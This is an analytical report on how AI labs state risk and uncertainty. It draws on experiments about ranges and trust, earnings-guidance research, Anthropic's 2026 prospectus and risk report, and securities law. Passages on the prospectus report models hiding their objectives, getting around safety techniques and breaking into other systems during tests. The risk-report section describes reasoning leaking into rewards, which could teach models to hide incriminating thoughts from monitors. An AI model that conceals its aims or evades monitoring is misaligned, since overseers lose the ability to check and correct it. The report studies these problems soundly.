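The result held outside the laboratory. In a test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, either alone or with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain (*d* = 0.19), but did not measurably change trust in the figure or in the statisticians. The result also held for migration, a contested subject. People who disliked immigration trusted migration statistics less than others did, but both groups reacted to a range in the same way.

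In one experiment, a range with no central figure, "between 17,000 and 215,000", reduced trust in the number, while the same range beside a best estimate did not. Dario Amodei also gave a range with no central figure when he put the chance that things go catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, apparently because readers did not take it as a sign of uncertainty. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. So an institution could probably publish a range that was far too narrow without readers noticing.

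Most statements about AI risk are forecasts, and people might judge uncertainty about the future differently from uncertainty about the past. The UK study tested this by giving some participants an estimate of the past week's deaths and others a forecast for the week ahead. The forecast had a much wider range, from 371 to 1,081 deaths a day. Participants saw the forecast as more uncertain than the estimate, but trusted it about as much.

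Some experiments have found that stating uncertainty lowers trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw projected COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, a pair of trials on whether people would wear glasses to protect against COVID-19, found that Norwegians considered one version of a message with a margin of error less trustworthy. The drop in the US was smaller and not statistically significant. Even so, the evidence overall gives little support to the belief that honest ranges lose the public's trust, and is consistent with Manski's doubt that people are unable to cope with uncertainty.

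### When the statement turns out wrong

The harm from overclaiming may appear only later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Both groups then read that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

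At first, people trusted the cautious announcement as much as the firm one. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the firm version (*d* = 0.34). Their intention to get vaccinated also fell further. The cautious speaker was wrong too, since 40% is outside the range of 50% to 70%, but admitting the limits of the data still seems to have helped. The two speeches differed in several phrases, however, so the experiment cannot show which differences mattered.

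McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, found something similar with inflation forecasts. They showed 1,600 people in the UK a central bank's forecast, either as a single line or as a fan chart, and then told them that the forecast had missed. Before the miss, the single line had kept people's expectations marginally steadier. The miss unsettled the people who had seen the line, especially when inflation moved away from the bank's target. People who had seen the fan chart were less unsettled. McMahon and colleagues call the chart an "insurance policy" for the bank's reputation.

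Admitting uncertainty helps forecasters more when they expect their errors to be exposed. A central bank's inflation forecasts can be checked against actual inflation every few months. A lab's claims about next year's models can also be checked, so admitting uncertainty should protect its credibility there. Its claims about catastrophic risk may never be tested, and a lab about to sell shares may care more about the coming weeks than about its credibility in three years. Even a failed forecast may cost it little money. Batteux and colleagues cite a study in which investors lost trust in forecasters who had hidden their uncertainty and then been wrong, but kept their money in the investment.

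### From lay readers to investors, regulators and boards

Most of the participants were students, sports fans or members of online panels, whereas the people with power over a lab are fund managers, directors and officials. The smaller body of research on professionals suggests that they handle ranges at least as well. Asay, Hribar and Quinto (2023), in *The Superficial Precision of Point Forecasts*, showed experienced investors a made-up earnings announcement with both single-figure and range forecasts. The investors overwhelmingly considered the range more informative and more credible, and market reactions to real forecasts suggest the same. Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, argue that investors first consider whether a single figure or a range suits the subject. On that view, a single figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe should make them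 suspicious.

McMahon and colleagues also compared 300 members of the public with 75 experts, including market participants, financial journalists and central bank staff. Half of the public group assumed that a forecast had little uncertainty when it came with no information about it. The experts were far more likely to recognize that they could not tell how uncertain the forecast was. But the expert group was small, included doctoral students, and was recruited through the researchers' own contacts.

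Professionals who understand a range can still ask for a single number. A consultant who makes population projections for local councils reports, in a blog post on Gaertig and Simmons, that planners usually want one figure for each year. They know the future is uncertain, but they have to explain the projections to elected officials, and a single number makes that easier. This is only one consultant's experience, but most of the experiments could not have detected such a demand, because they measured whether people believed or followed a statement, not how they would explain it to someone else. A regulator who has to defend a decision to a minister may be in the same position as the planners.

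Labs also differ from most of the speakers in these experiments because they profit from the product they are assessing. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a closer parallel, a study of statements about an acne medicine's side effects. People found the messenger less credible when the risk was given as a range instead of a single figure. When the range was fairly narrow, a drug company still lost credibility but a local clinician did not. If AI labs are like the drug company, the reassuring results for government statisticians may not apply to them.

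A company that people distrust could lose credibility whether it claims absolute safety or admits uncertainty. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*, a paper on personalized nutrition, cites evidence that people distrust claims of absolute safety more than admissions of uncertainty. It also cites interviews suggesting that, where trust is already low, such admissions can sound like attempts to avoid accountability.

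The kind of uncertainty also matters. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty, which is about a number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. A margin of error on a test score is direct uncertainty, while doubt about whether the test measures the danger at all is indirect. That doubt is often the larger problem for AI risk, and it can't easily be expressed as a range.

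Experiments on such caveats have had mixed results. In one study that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, readers of news articles about cancer research trusted scientists more when they acknowledged their study's limitations. In another, a scientist who called an estimate of long COVID "of limited significance" lost trust. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* suggests showing gaps in the evidence, for instance as empty cells in a standard table, and argues that this could make a source more credible. A lab could do the same in a system card by leaving a blank beside each danger it had not tested for.

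Competitors and critics may also contradict a lab in public. *Conflictive Uncertainty* reports that, in experiments on medical advice, people found sources about half a standard deviation less credible when their information conflicted than when it was ambiguous. The gap was nearly as large when the sources were doctors. If one lab firmly says a danger is remote and another firmly says it is close, both may lose more credibility than if each had given a wide range.

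No experiment seems to have tested how people, including professional investors, respond to more and less certain versions of an AI company's statements about risk. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is one of the nearest. It asked people how effective they thought AI safety testing was, but it varied how humanlike the language about AI was rather than how certain. A more direct test would give fund managers or regulators the same set of results with different conclusions: that the model is below the threshold, that the chance it is above is 5% to 20%, or that the lab does not know. The fund managers would then price the company's shares, or the regulators would decide on the model's release. The test would measure these decisions rather than trust, because a reader can trust a range and still act on the firm answer.

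## Company filings: how firms state forecasts and risks to investors

Many public companies publish earnings guidance, a forecast of the year's profit per share, because investors want to know what the company will earn. Managers choose whether to give guidance and how precise to make it. They might say "$1.10", "between 90 cents and $1.30" or just "better than last year". The company reports the actual figure within months. Anyone can therefore check thousands of these forecasts, made to people with money at stake, against the results, and no similar record exists for statements about AI risk.

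Hayward and Fitza (2017), in *Pseudo-Precision?*, cite earlier work in which companies met their annual guidance only about 6% of the time, which suggests that their forecasts are often too precise. Managers could avoid most of these misses by giving wider ranges, but few do.

### Narrower forecasts after a setback

Hayward and Fitza suspected that a precise forecast makes managers look in control, and that managers want this most when they have just looked incompetent. They tested the idea on annual guidance from US public companies for 2005 to 2011, with 4,728 forecasts in the main analysis. About nine in ten forecasts in their data were ranges, with an average width of 8 cents, and nearly all the rest were single figures. They measured precision by the width of the range in cents, adjusted for the size of the forecast, because a four-cent range is more precise around 50 cents than around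 five.

Hayward and Fitza looked at three kinds of setback: missing the company's own guidance the year before, having shares that had recently lagged the rest of the industry, and announcing an acquisition that investors disliked. Guidance ranges were narrower after all three, although a cautious manager would have widened them. Hayward and Fitza put the narrowing at 2.9 cents after missed guidance, 1.9 cents after lagging shares and 4 cents after an unpopular acquisition.

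Those sizes are probably too large, though the direction of the effect is more certain. The paper's correlations imply that, before any adjustments, ranges were about half a cent narrower after missed guidance and one cent narrower after an unpopular acquisition. The estimates of 0.30 and 0.42 would be close to these gaps if they were in cents, but Hayward and Fitza read them as standard deviations, and one standard deviation is about nine cents.

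Managers who raised their forecasts usually gave wider ranges, apparently to reduce the risk of being wrong. Those who raised them after missing guidance or making an unpopular acquisition did not. Audiences are most doubtful of managers who promise better results right after a failure, and these managers seem to respond by sounding more exact.

Investors rewarded precise forecasts. Each one-cent reduction in the width of a forecast range was associated with an extra return of about 0.06% around the announcement, after adjusting for market movements. At that rate, replacing an average range with a single figure would add about half a percent, or roughly $9 million for the average company in the sample. The effect was about the same for forecasts that raised expectations and those that lowered them, although it fell just short of conventional statistical significance in each group alone. If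 precision had only made forecasts more believable, it should have made prices fall further on bad news. Hayward and Fitza conclude that precision improved investors' impression of the managers themselves.

This seems to contradict Asay and colleagues' finding that experienced investors considered ranges more credible than single figures. But few forecasts in the 2005 to 2011 data were single figures, so the result mostly reflects a comparison between narrow and wide ranges. Investors may prefer narrow ranges to both single figures and wide ranges. If so, an AI lab that put a risk at "5% to 8%" might be better received than one that said "6%" or "1% to 30%", regardless of what its evidence could support.

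### Vaguer forecasts when the news is bad

Managers do not always narrow their forecasts under pressure. In *The Roles that Forecast Surprise and Forecast Error Play*, Choi, Myers and colleagues (2010) studied 16,872 earnings forecasts from 1995 to 2004. They ranked single figures as the most precise, then ranges, then statements that gave only a minimum, a maximum or a description in words. They measured each forecast's surprise by its distance from analysts' expectations, or by how far the share price moved.

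Managers stated news less precisely the more surprising it was, and the link was stronger for bad news than for good. Choi and colleagues attribute this to fear of lawsuits. Shareholders are more likely to sue after a large fall in the share price, and a vague forecast makes the size of the bad news harder to see and is harder to prove wrong later. They cite an earlier study in which 28 of 45 shareholder lawsuits arose from misleading earnings forecasts or early disclosures of earnings, and a survey in which some chief financial officers admitted they don't mind "fuzziness" when they disclose bad news.

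Forecasts that missed actual earnings by more had also been less precise, especially when earnings fell short. Investors who treat a wide range as a sign that managers are unsure will therefore often be right, although managers also widen ranges for other reasons.

Both studies' findings are consistent with managers wanting to look competent after an old failure and to soften the news of a new one. If AI labs behave the same way, they should be most precise when rebuilding trust after an embarrassment and least precise when first reporting that a model is more dangerous than people thought.

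### From a correlation to a motive

These studies report correlations because researchers can't randomly assign companies to miss earnings expectations. Managers may give narrow ranges to impress people, because they know more, or because investors demanded a firm number. Each study uses its own method to try to separate motive from knowledge.

Hayward and Fitza argue that a setback should leave managers less confident, so if their forecasts then become more precise, confidence is unlikely to be the reason. They also adjusted for how accurate the company's past guidance had been, how much its share price varied and how precise forecasts in its industry usually were. In a further test, they adjusted for how inaccurate the new forecast was.

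But a setback can change what managers know. A company that missed its guidance may replace its finance chief or track costs more closely, and then have good reason to give a narrower range. Its investors may also demand more certainty, and the data don't show whether a manager narrowed the range to satisfy them or freely chose to do so as a tactic. Companies that cannot predict their results may also stop giving guidance. Companies in the wider dataset gave it in only 38% of years, and the statistical correction for this depends on having modeled the reasons for silence correctly. Hayward and Fitza acknowledge that they did not observe managers' intentions.

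Choi and colleagues find that managers are vaguer about bad news than about equally surprising good news. If uncertainty were the only reason for vagueness, managers should be about equally vague in both cases, so the difference suggests another cause, plausibly the risk of lawsuits. But bad news may also be harder to forecast. A company that has just lost its largest customer, for example, does not know how many others will follow. The study's measure of uncertainty is also imperfect because it uses the forecast's eventual error, and managers have some freedom to adjust the accounts until earnings match the number they announced.

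Research on managers' share sales comes closer to showing a motive. *Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision* (Cheng, Luo and Yue, 2013) found that managers stated good news more precisely, and bad news less precisely, before selling their own shares. Managers could gain from this pattern, but it doesn't prove that they changed their precision for that reason, since they choose when to sell and may do so when they are unusually sure of good results.

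Researchers have found that single-figure forecasts of capital spending are less accurate than ranges, even though managers should know more about their own spending plans than about their profits. If managers gave single figures only when they were best informed, those figures would be more accurate than ranges. The result suggests that managers give more precise forecasts than their knowledge justifies, but honest overconfidence could explain this as easily as a wish to impress.

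### When a risk factor tells investors something

A company gains little from being precise in a risk factor, and it doesn't have to say how likely the harm is. The threat of lawsuits gives its lawyers a reason to add warnings, and they have little reason to remove any because a warning that never comes true does the company almost no harm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, discourages risk factors that could apply to any company, but many still appear in filings.

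Even so, risk factors contain some information. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that share prices reflected what they wrote. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured how much of each risk section consisted of specifics such as names, dates and amounts. They found that investors reacted more strongly to more specific filings, and that analysts judged those companies' risks better. For example, a company that names its main customers and gives their share of sales tells investors more than one that writes "we depend on a few customers".

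*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies and found that the share mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, and many gave few details about the risks or what they were doing about them. Most of these companies use AI or compete with firms that do, so their reports are a weak standard for judging a company whose product is the source of the risk.

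The research suggests asking whether a rival could file the same risk factor unchanged, and whether anything could show it to be false.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, 2026 was the first time the company had to describe AI's dangers in a document that its officers and directors had to sign. The State of AI had pointed out the signing requirement beforehand. Semafor, curious how the lawyers would word the warning, tried drafting one itself.

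The filing has 69,800 words of risk factors, which make up 29% of its text and are the most in Mills's comparison of technology companies. Quantinuum came next, with 50,400. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, which also develops AI. But length is a poor measure of how informative the warnings are, and some are much more informative than others.

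The best-known risk statement is also among the least specific. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the whole sentence, which begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if nobody takes appropriate precautions. The sentence attributes these concerns to unnamed people and gives no probability or date. Anthropic doesn't say whether it shares them, and any of its rivals could use nearly the same sentence in their own filings.

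Elsewhere the company is more direct. It concedes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" and that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to build chemical or biological weapons. The filing also describes security incidents in which four models got into other organizations' systems during tests. Evidence could contradict these statements because they are about the past and present.

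The warnings about safety falling behind are somewhere in between. Mills reports that Anthropic says its success depends largely on building the best models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. The word "may" makes this warning impossible to disprove, but passages quoted by Nolan explain how it could happen. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Investors learn more from this than from the sentence about humanity, because it identifies a weakness in the company's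 own methods.

The table compares five of the warnings, including one that Anthropic added a week later.

| Warning | Kind of statement | What could show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Report of other people's concerns | Only proof that nobody had raised them |
| Abilities may advance faster than safety measures | Possibility | Nothing |
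| People have circumvented safeguards | Past fact | Company records |
| The most capable models have shown abilities that could help weapon makers | Past fact | Tests of the models |
| AI may "imminently" speed up the company's research enough to meet a definition in its safety framework | Possibility, based on internal estimates | Internal estimates that pointed the other way |

Anthropic is most specific about what has already happened and least specific about the worst that could happen. Fear of lawsuits would produce this pattern, since a company would be in legal trouble if it hid a known incident and would have to defend any probability of extinction it published. Honest writers would produce it too, because they know more about the past than about the future.

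Anthropic's prospectus also warns investors that the company's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. A plaintiff could, for instance, ask why a company released a particular model after its chief executive had publicly estimated the chance of disaster. Companies list unlikely problems in these sections, so the warning doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic has changed a statement because of this risk. But it is unusually direct evidence that the company sees a legal risk in speaking candidly, and that risk is greater for a number than for a vague expression of concern.

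### What changed before the shares went on sale

On November 2, a week after the first filing, Anthropic filed an amendment with new text about its safety framework. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to the company's internal estimates. Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety requirements. The disclosure is specific to Anthropic because it refers to the company's own threshold and estimates.

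The first filing had been less definite about the same subject. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in development until afterward. The two statements are compatible, since a company can expect an acceleration and still miss its start. But the combination is awkward for investors, because the company may be close to a threshold and may not notice when it crosses it.

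The new warning may also have been good for business. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to rivals if the plan fails. On that reading, the company was telling investors that the plan was about to work. The company also had disappointing news to offset. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth had slowed and that the company had gone from an operating profit back to an operating loss. The company's behavior looks a little like that of the managers who became more precise after a setback. A simpler explanation is that its estimates had changed and it had to tell investors. One amendment is not enough to show which explanation is right.

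Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, which implies an offer price of about $83. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

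The share price is not good evidence that investors judged the danger to be small. They had heard most of the warnings from Anthropic for years, so the price may already have reflected them. A share price is also a poor measure of this particular risk. An investor who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone has no financial reason to pay less for the shares, since in that case they would not be alive to use the money. In a smaller disaster, an investor can lose no more than the price of the shares, however much harm other people suffer.

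### "Low" in July and "catastrophic" in October

Three months before the prospectus, Anthropic concluded in a risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, an outside evaluator, later reviewed that finding. The report's "low" and the prospectus's "catastrophic or existential" look like different accounts written for different audiences.

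The finding of low risk and the prospectus mostly cover different risks, so a person could believe both without contradiction. The finding covers one cause of harm, misalignment, in the models Anthropic had at one date. The prospectus also covers misuse, accidents and war, and it includes risks from future systems, including those of other companies.

The numbers can be reconciled too. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe were 1% in every half-year, which many readers would call low. Over ten years, the chance would be about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18), within Dario Amodei's range of 10% to 25%. A lab could therefore report a low risk twice a year for a decade while its chief executive was right to be alarmed. Readers learn little from the word "low" unless they know what period it covers and what probability it stands for.

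According to a summary on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic concluded in the risk report that the benefits of deploying its models still outweighed the risks, but that this could change as the models became more capable. The prospectus makes much the same point.

The two documents come closest to contradicting each other on measurement. A finding of low risk depends on being able to tell whether a model is misaligned. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at hiding their objectives and that its ability to measure alignment might decline. If models can already hide their objectives to some extent, a test that finds no misalignment is weaker evidence that there is none. The risk may still have been low, but the company should have been less confident that it was.

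The risk report contained specific evidence on this problem. According to Webull, Anthropic disclosed that text from its models' private reasoning had accidentally leaked into the calculation of rewards during training, in an estimated 2.7% of episodes for two models. Anthropic described this estimate as a lower bound and aimed to bring the rate below 0.1%. A model rewarded or penalized for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. The estimate is much more informative than the prospectus's broad warning that measurement may become harder, but an investor who read only the prospectus would not see it.

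The consequences of each statement may matter as much as its wording. A warning of catastrophe in a prospectus gives the company some legal protection and does not require it to do anything. If a risk report found high risk, the company would have to show that the benefits still justified the danger, and would face hard questions if it continued. Anthropic's alarming statement is therefore in the prospectus, where alarm places little burden on the company, and its reassuring one is in the risk report, where alarm would place the most. We would expect this pattern if incentives shaped the statements, but also if both statements were sincere, because they address such different questions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

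A better test would compare answers to the same question. Anthropic could state, both to investors and in its risk report, how likely it thinks its current models are to cause a catastrophe in the next year. If the answers differed, or only one included a number, it would be much harder to dismiss the difference in audience as an explanation.

### Whose harm, and what the company promises

Chakravorti's main criticism is that the prospectus counts only what AI could cost Anthropic's shareholders. Harm to anyone else appears only when it might become a cost to the company. For example, in a sentence that Carpenter mocks, Anthropic warns that a flaw in one model could pass into later ones and build up in ways that are hard to detect, and that its ability to deploy useful models could suffer if it cannot manage such risks.

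Chakravorti compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he had assembled with Oxfam. He found that the filing mentions people's overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills among AI users. He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement", because it is a public benefit corporation and the law requires it to weigh the interests of people its conduct affects. His description of the filing is fair, but a securities filing is meant to inform potential investors, so the omissions support the case for a separate document more than they show a fault in the filing.

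Another objection is that the warnings don't commit Anthropic to anything. The company can say that safety may fall behind and then let it fall behind. If anything, disclosing the danger strengthens its position when shareholders complain. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic does not offer to slow down unless the whole industry does, and thinks the filing understates both the danger and how much the company is willing to give up for safety. Because a company gives up so little by including a risk factor, doing so is weak evidence that the company believes what it says.

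Mills calls the filing unusually candid and writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors. She and Mowshowitz disagree mainly because they compare it with different things. The filing is extraordinarily frank next to other companies' prospectuses but rather guarded next to what Anthropic's own leaders say in interviews. The interviews are the better comparison for judging whether investors get a softer message than the public, because the speaker is the same and the audience is different.

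It is too early to say whether other labs would write the same way. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026 with a risk section that had fewer than half as many pages. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also submitted a draft prospectus, but confidentially. Once it is public, readers can compare how two companies with similar technology describe the same dangers to the same kind of investor.

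## Statutes and court rulings: which statements the law punishes and which it lets pass

Fear of lawsuits could explain why Anthropic's prospectus is specific about past incidents and vague about extinction. How reasonable that fear is depends on what the law punishes. US securities law punishes statements that are false or misleading on a point investors would care about, including statements that mislead by leaving something out. It doesn't generally require companies to say how uncertain they are.

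Investors who sue for fraud over an ordinary statement, such as a remark in an interview, must show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. They don't have to show this for the registration statement a company files to sell new shares. The company is liable for an important error in that document even if everyone who worked on it was honest, so the same claim is riskier there than in an interview.

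### What the securities rules reward

The SEC's rule on risk factors encourages companies to list many warnings, because leaving out a danger is riskier for them than listing too many.

Vague claims carry less legal risk because courts dismiss suits over puffery, on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a suit against the carmaker Stellantis and found most of the disputed statements to be puffery, forecasts or irrelevant, according to Bloomberg Government's *Stellantis Beats Investor Suit Over Alleged Channel Stuffing* (2026).

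The law also gives opinions some protection. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) describes a suit that accused the software company GitLab of overstating what its AI tools could do. The court dismissed it in August 2025, partly because GitLab had used phrases such as "we believe" and "we feel". But the Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, or leaves out facts that undercut its basis. A lab that wrote "we believe the risk is low" could be liable if it didn't disclose that it had skipped the most relevant test.

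Since 1995, a safe harbor has protected a public company's forecast if the company identifies it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must show that the speaker knew the forecast was false. This favors firm claims surrounded by warnings, and those claims can be far more precise than the evidence allows. But companies that miss their forecasts still get sued. Milstead and Foster (2026), two lawyers who advise companies on these suits, cite studies in which at least one in four securities claims rested partly on results that fell short of earlier expectations.

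The safe harbor excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Courts have a similar doctrine that may still protect a forecast with good warnings, but a company has less protection when it first sells shares, which is when investors are most curious about its future. The exclusion gives the company a reason to leave forecasts out of its prospectus. Anthropic can use the safe harbor now that its shares trade publicly. If legal risk was holding back its forecasts, its later reports to shareholders should contain more of them.

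Warnings can also make fraud harder to prove. In December 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over Tesla's claims about self-driving cars. Tesla had warned that the technology was highly complex and still changing, which weakened the argument that missed deadlines were deliberate deception. Careful wording also helped. According to Pao, Waxman and Piroli, Elon Musk had claimed that people drove more safely with the system's help, not that the system drove more safely than people. A precise claim can therefore be legally safe if it is narrow enough to be true.

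A warning gives little protection if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. The same appeals court let suits against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 go ahead on this ground. Facebook had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data, but investors alleged that it knew the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica already had. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. These rulings favor firm statements only about the past. They help explain why Anthropic's prospectus says that people "have been" getting around its safeguards before warning that they may do so again.

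### What the Cruise ruling punished

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. GM's share price fell as the details came out, and investors sued over what the companies had told them about the technology and the crash.

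Judge Shalina Kumar ruled in March 2025 on which of the investors' claims could go forward (FindLaw, *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, 2025). At this stage a court assumes the investors' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that anyone lied.

| Statement | Did the investors plausibly show it was false or misleading? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cars were "fully driverless" | No, because in context it meant that no safety driver was in the car | Dismissed |
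| The cars ran with "the human out of the loop" | Yes | Dismissed, because the investors had not shown that the speaker knew |
| The cars had "Level 4" autonomy | Yes | Went forward against Cruise and two of its executives |
| The cars were "safer than a human driver" | No, because the investors gave no comparable facts about human drivers | Dismissed |
| The taxi stopped when it hit the pedestrian | Yes, and Cruise did not dispute it | Went forward against Cruise and its chief executive |

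The Society of Automotive Engineers' definition of Level 4 requires a car to do all the driving itself in the conditions it was designed for, and to get itself to a safe stop when it can't continue. The investors alleged that remote workers directed Cruise's cars 2% to 4% of the time, and that the cars often stalled in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles. Kumar could compare each allegation with the definition.

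Cruise and GM had repeatedly explained that "fully driverless" meant a car with no safety driver inside, and had disclosed that remote workers assisted the cars. By that definition, the claim could be true even if those workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles, as the complaint alleged.

Cruise's claim that its cars were safer than a human driver survived the investors' challenge for a different reason. The investors had plenty of examples of the cars driving erratically, but no evidence that people drove any better. It would be similarly hard to disprove a lab's claim that its model gives a would-be attacker little more help than a search engine does, because a critic would need to know how well attackers do with a search engine.

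### The incentive to avoid defined terms

Pao, Waxman and Piroli conclude from the ruling that technical terms are dangerous because judges lack the expertise to evaluate them early in a case. They expect companies to turn to "broader, less precise descriptions" and call this trend unfortunate. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), by lawyers from the same firm, advises companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public because such language is harder to measure against a definition.

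A lab that followed this advice would write "we have strong protections against biological misuse", which would probably pass as puffery, instead of "the model does not reach our threshold for biological weapons", a rule-out claim that outsiders could prove wrong. Investors and the public would lose the more useful statement, although it is also more likely to be overprecise.

The opinion supports vagueness less than the advice suggests. Kumar worked through the engineers' definition in detail and left open only questions of fact. Plain language didn't protect the phrase "the human out of the loop" either. She found that an investor could reasonably take it to mean that the cars drove without human help, and the claim failed only on the question of what the speaker knew. She let "fully driverless" pass because the companies had explained what they meant by it. A lab could protect itself the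 same way by defining its threshold and stating the limits of its tests. Whether labs do this or become vaguer may depend more on their lawyers' advice than on the ruling.

Labs also differ from carmakers in that they write their own definitions. Cruise couldn't change the meaning of Level 4, but a lab can define a threshold so loosely that almost any model could be said to fall below it.

### What executives knew, and what regulators heard

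The Level 4 claims depended on what each executive had seen. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its chief operating officer allegedly received monthly reports on how often remote workers intervened, and briefings on the most serious safety risks. Kumar found it plausible that they had at least recklessly ignored the truth. Mary Barra, who was GM's chief executive and chaired Cruise's board, had also called the cars Level 4. She received quarterly updates, but nothing in the complaint suggested that they contained facts that contradicted her.

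Lab executives who receive detailed reports about failures take a greater legal risk when they speak confidently in public than those who receive only summaries. Executives who get the detailed reports can respond by speaking more carefully or, if they are less honest, by asking for shorter reports.

Cruise's account of the crash was a plainer case. The company gave journalists a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, and talking points saying the car had stopped on impact. It told some regulators the full story but kept the full video from others. Kumar saw no legitimate reason for this and treated it as evidence of intent to deceive. Pao, Brien and Quinn conclude that a company's reports to regulators can become a benchmark for its public statements. A company can meet that benchmark by being equally candid or equally vague with regulators and the public.

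Cruise had made these statements to the press, not to shareholders. Kumar still found them connected to trading in GM's shares because analysts would have considered them when valuing the company. By the same reasoning, investors in a publicly traded lab might be able to sue over a system card or an essay by its chief executive.

In February 2026, Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives because they had not made the statements still in dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). She left the claims against Cruise in place.

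### California: a duty to speak, but not to conclude

Securities law mostly polices what companies choose to say about AI, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires labs to publish information about risk. Developers of the largest models must publish a safety framework and comply with it if their annual revenue is above $500 million. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. A system card can serve as this report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

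SB 53 doesn't require a lab to say definitively whether a model is dangerous. A lab must describe how it sets and assesses its thresholds, but it chooses them itself. It could report "we cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold" or state, without a margin of error, that "the model is below the threshold". In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that nobody checks whether a lab's commitments are adequate or whether it keeps them. The group adds that the law doesn't require a lab to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use.

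SB 53 also forbids labs from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large labs, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It doesn't cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Lawmakers added this exception late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

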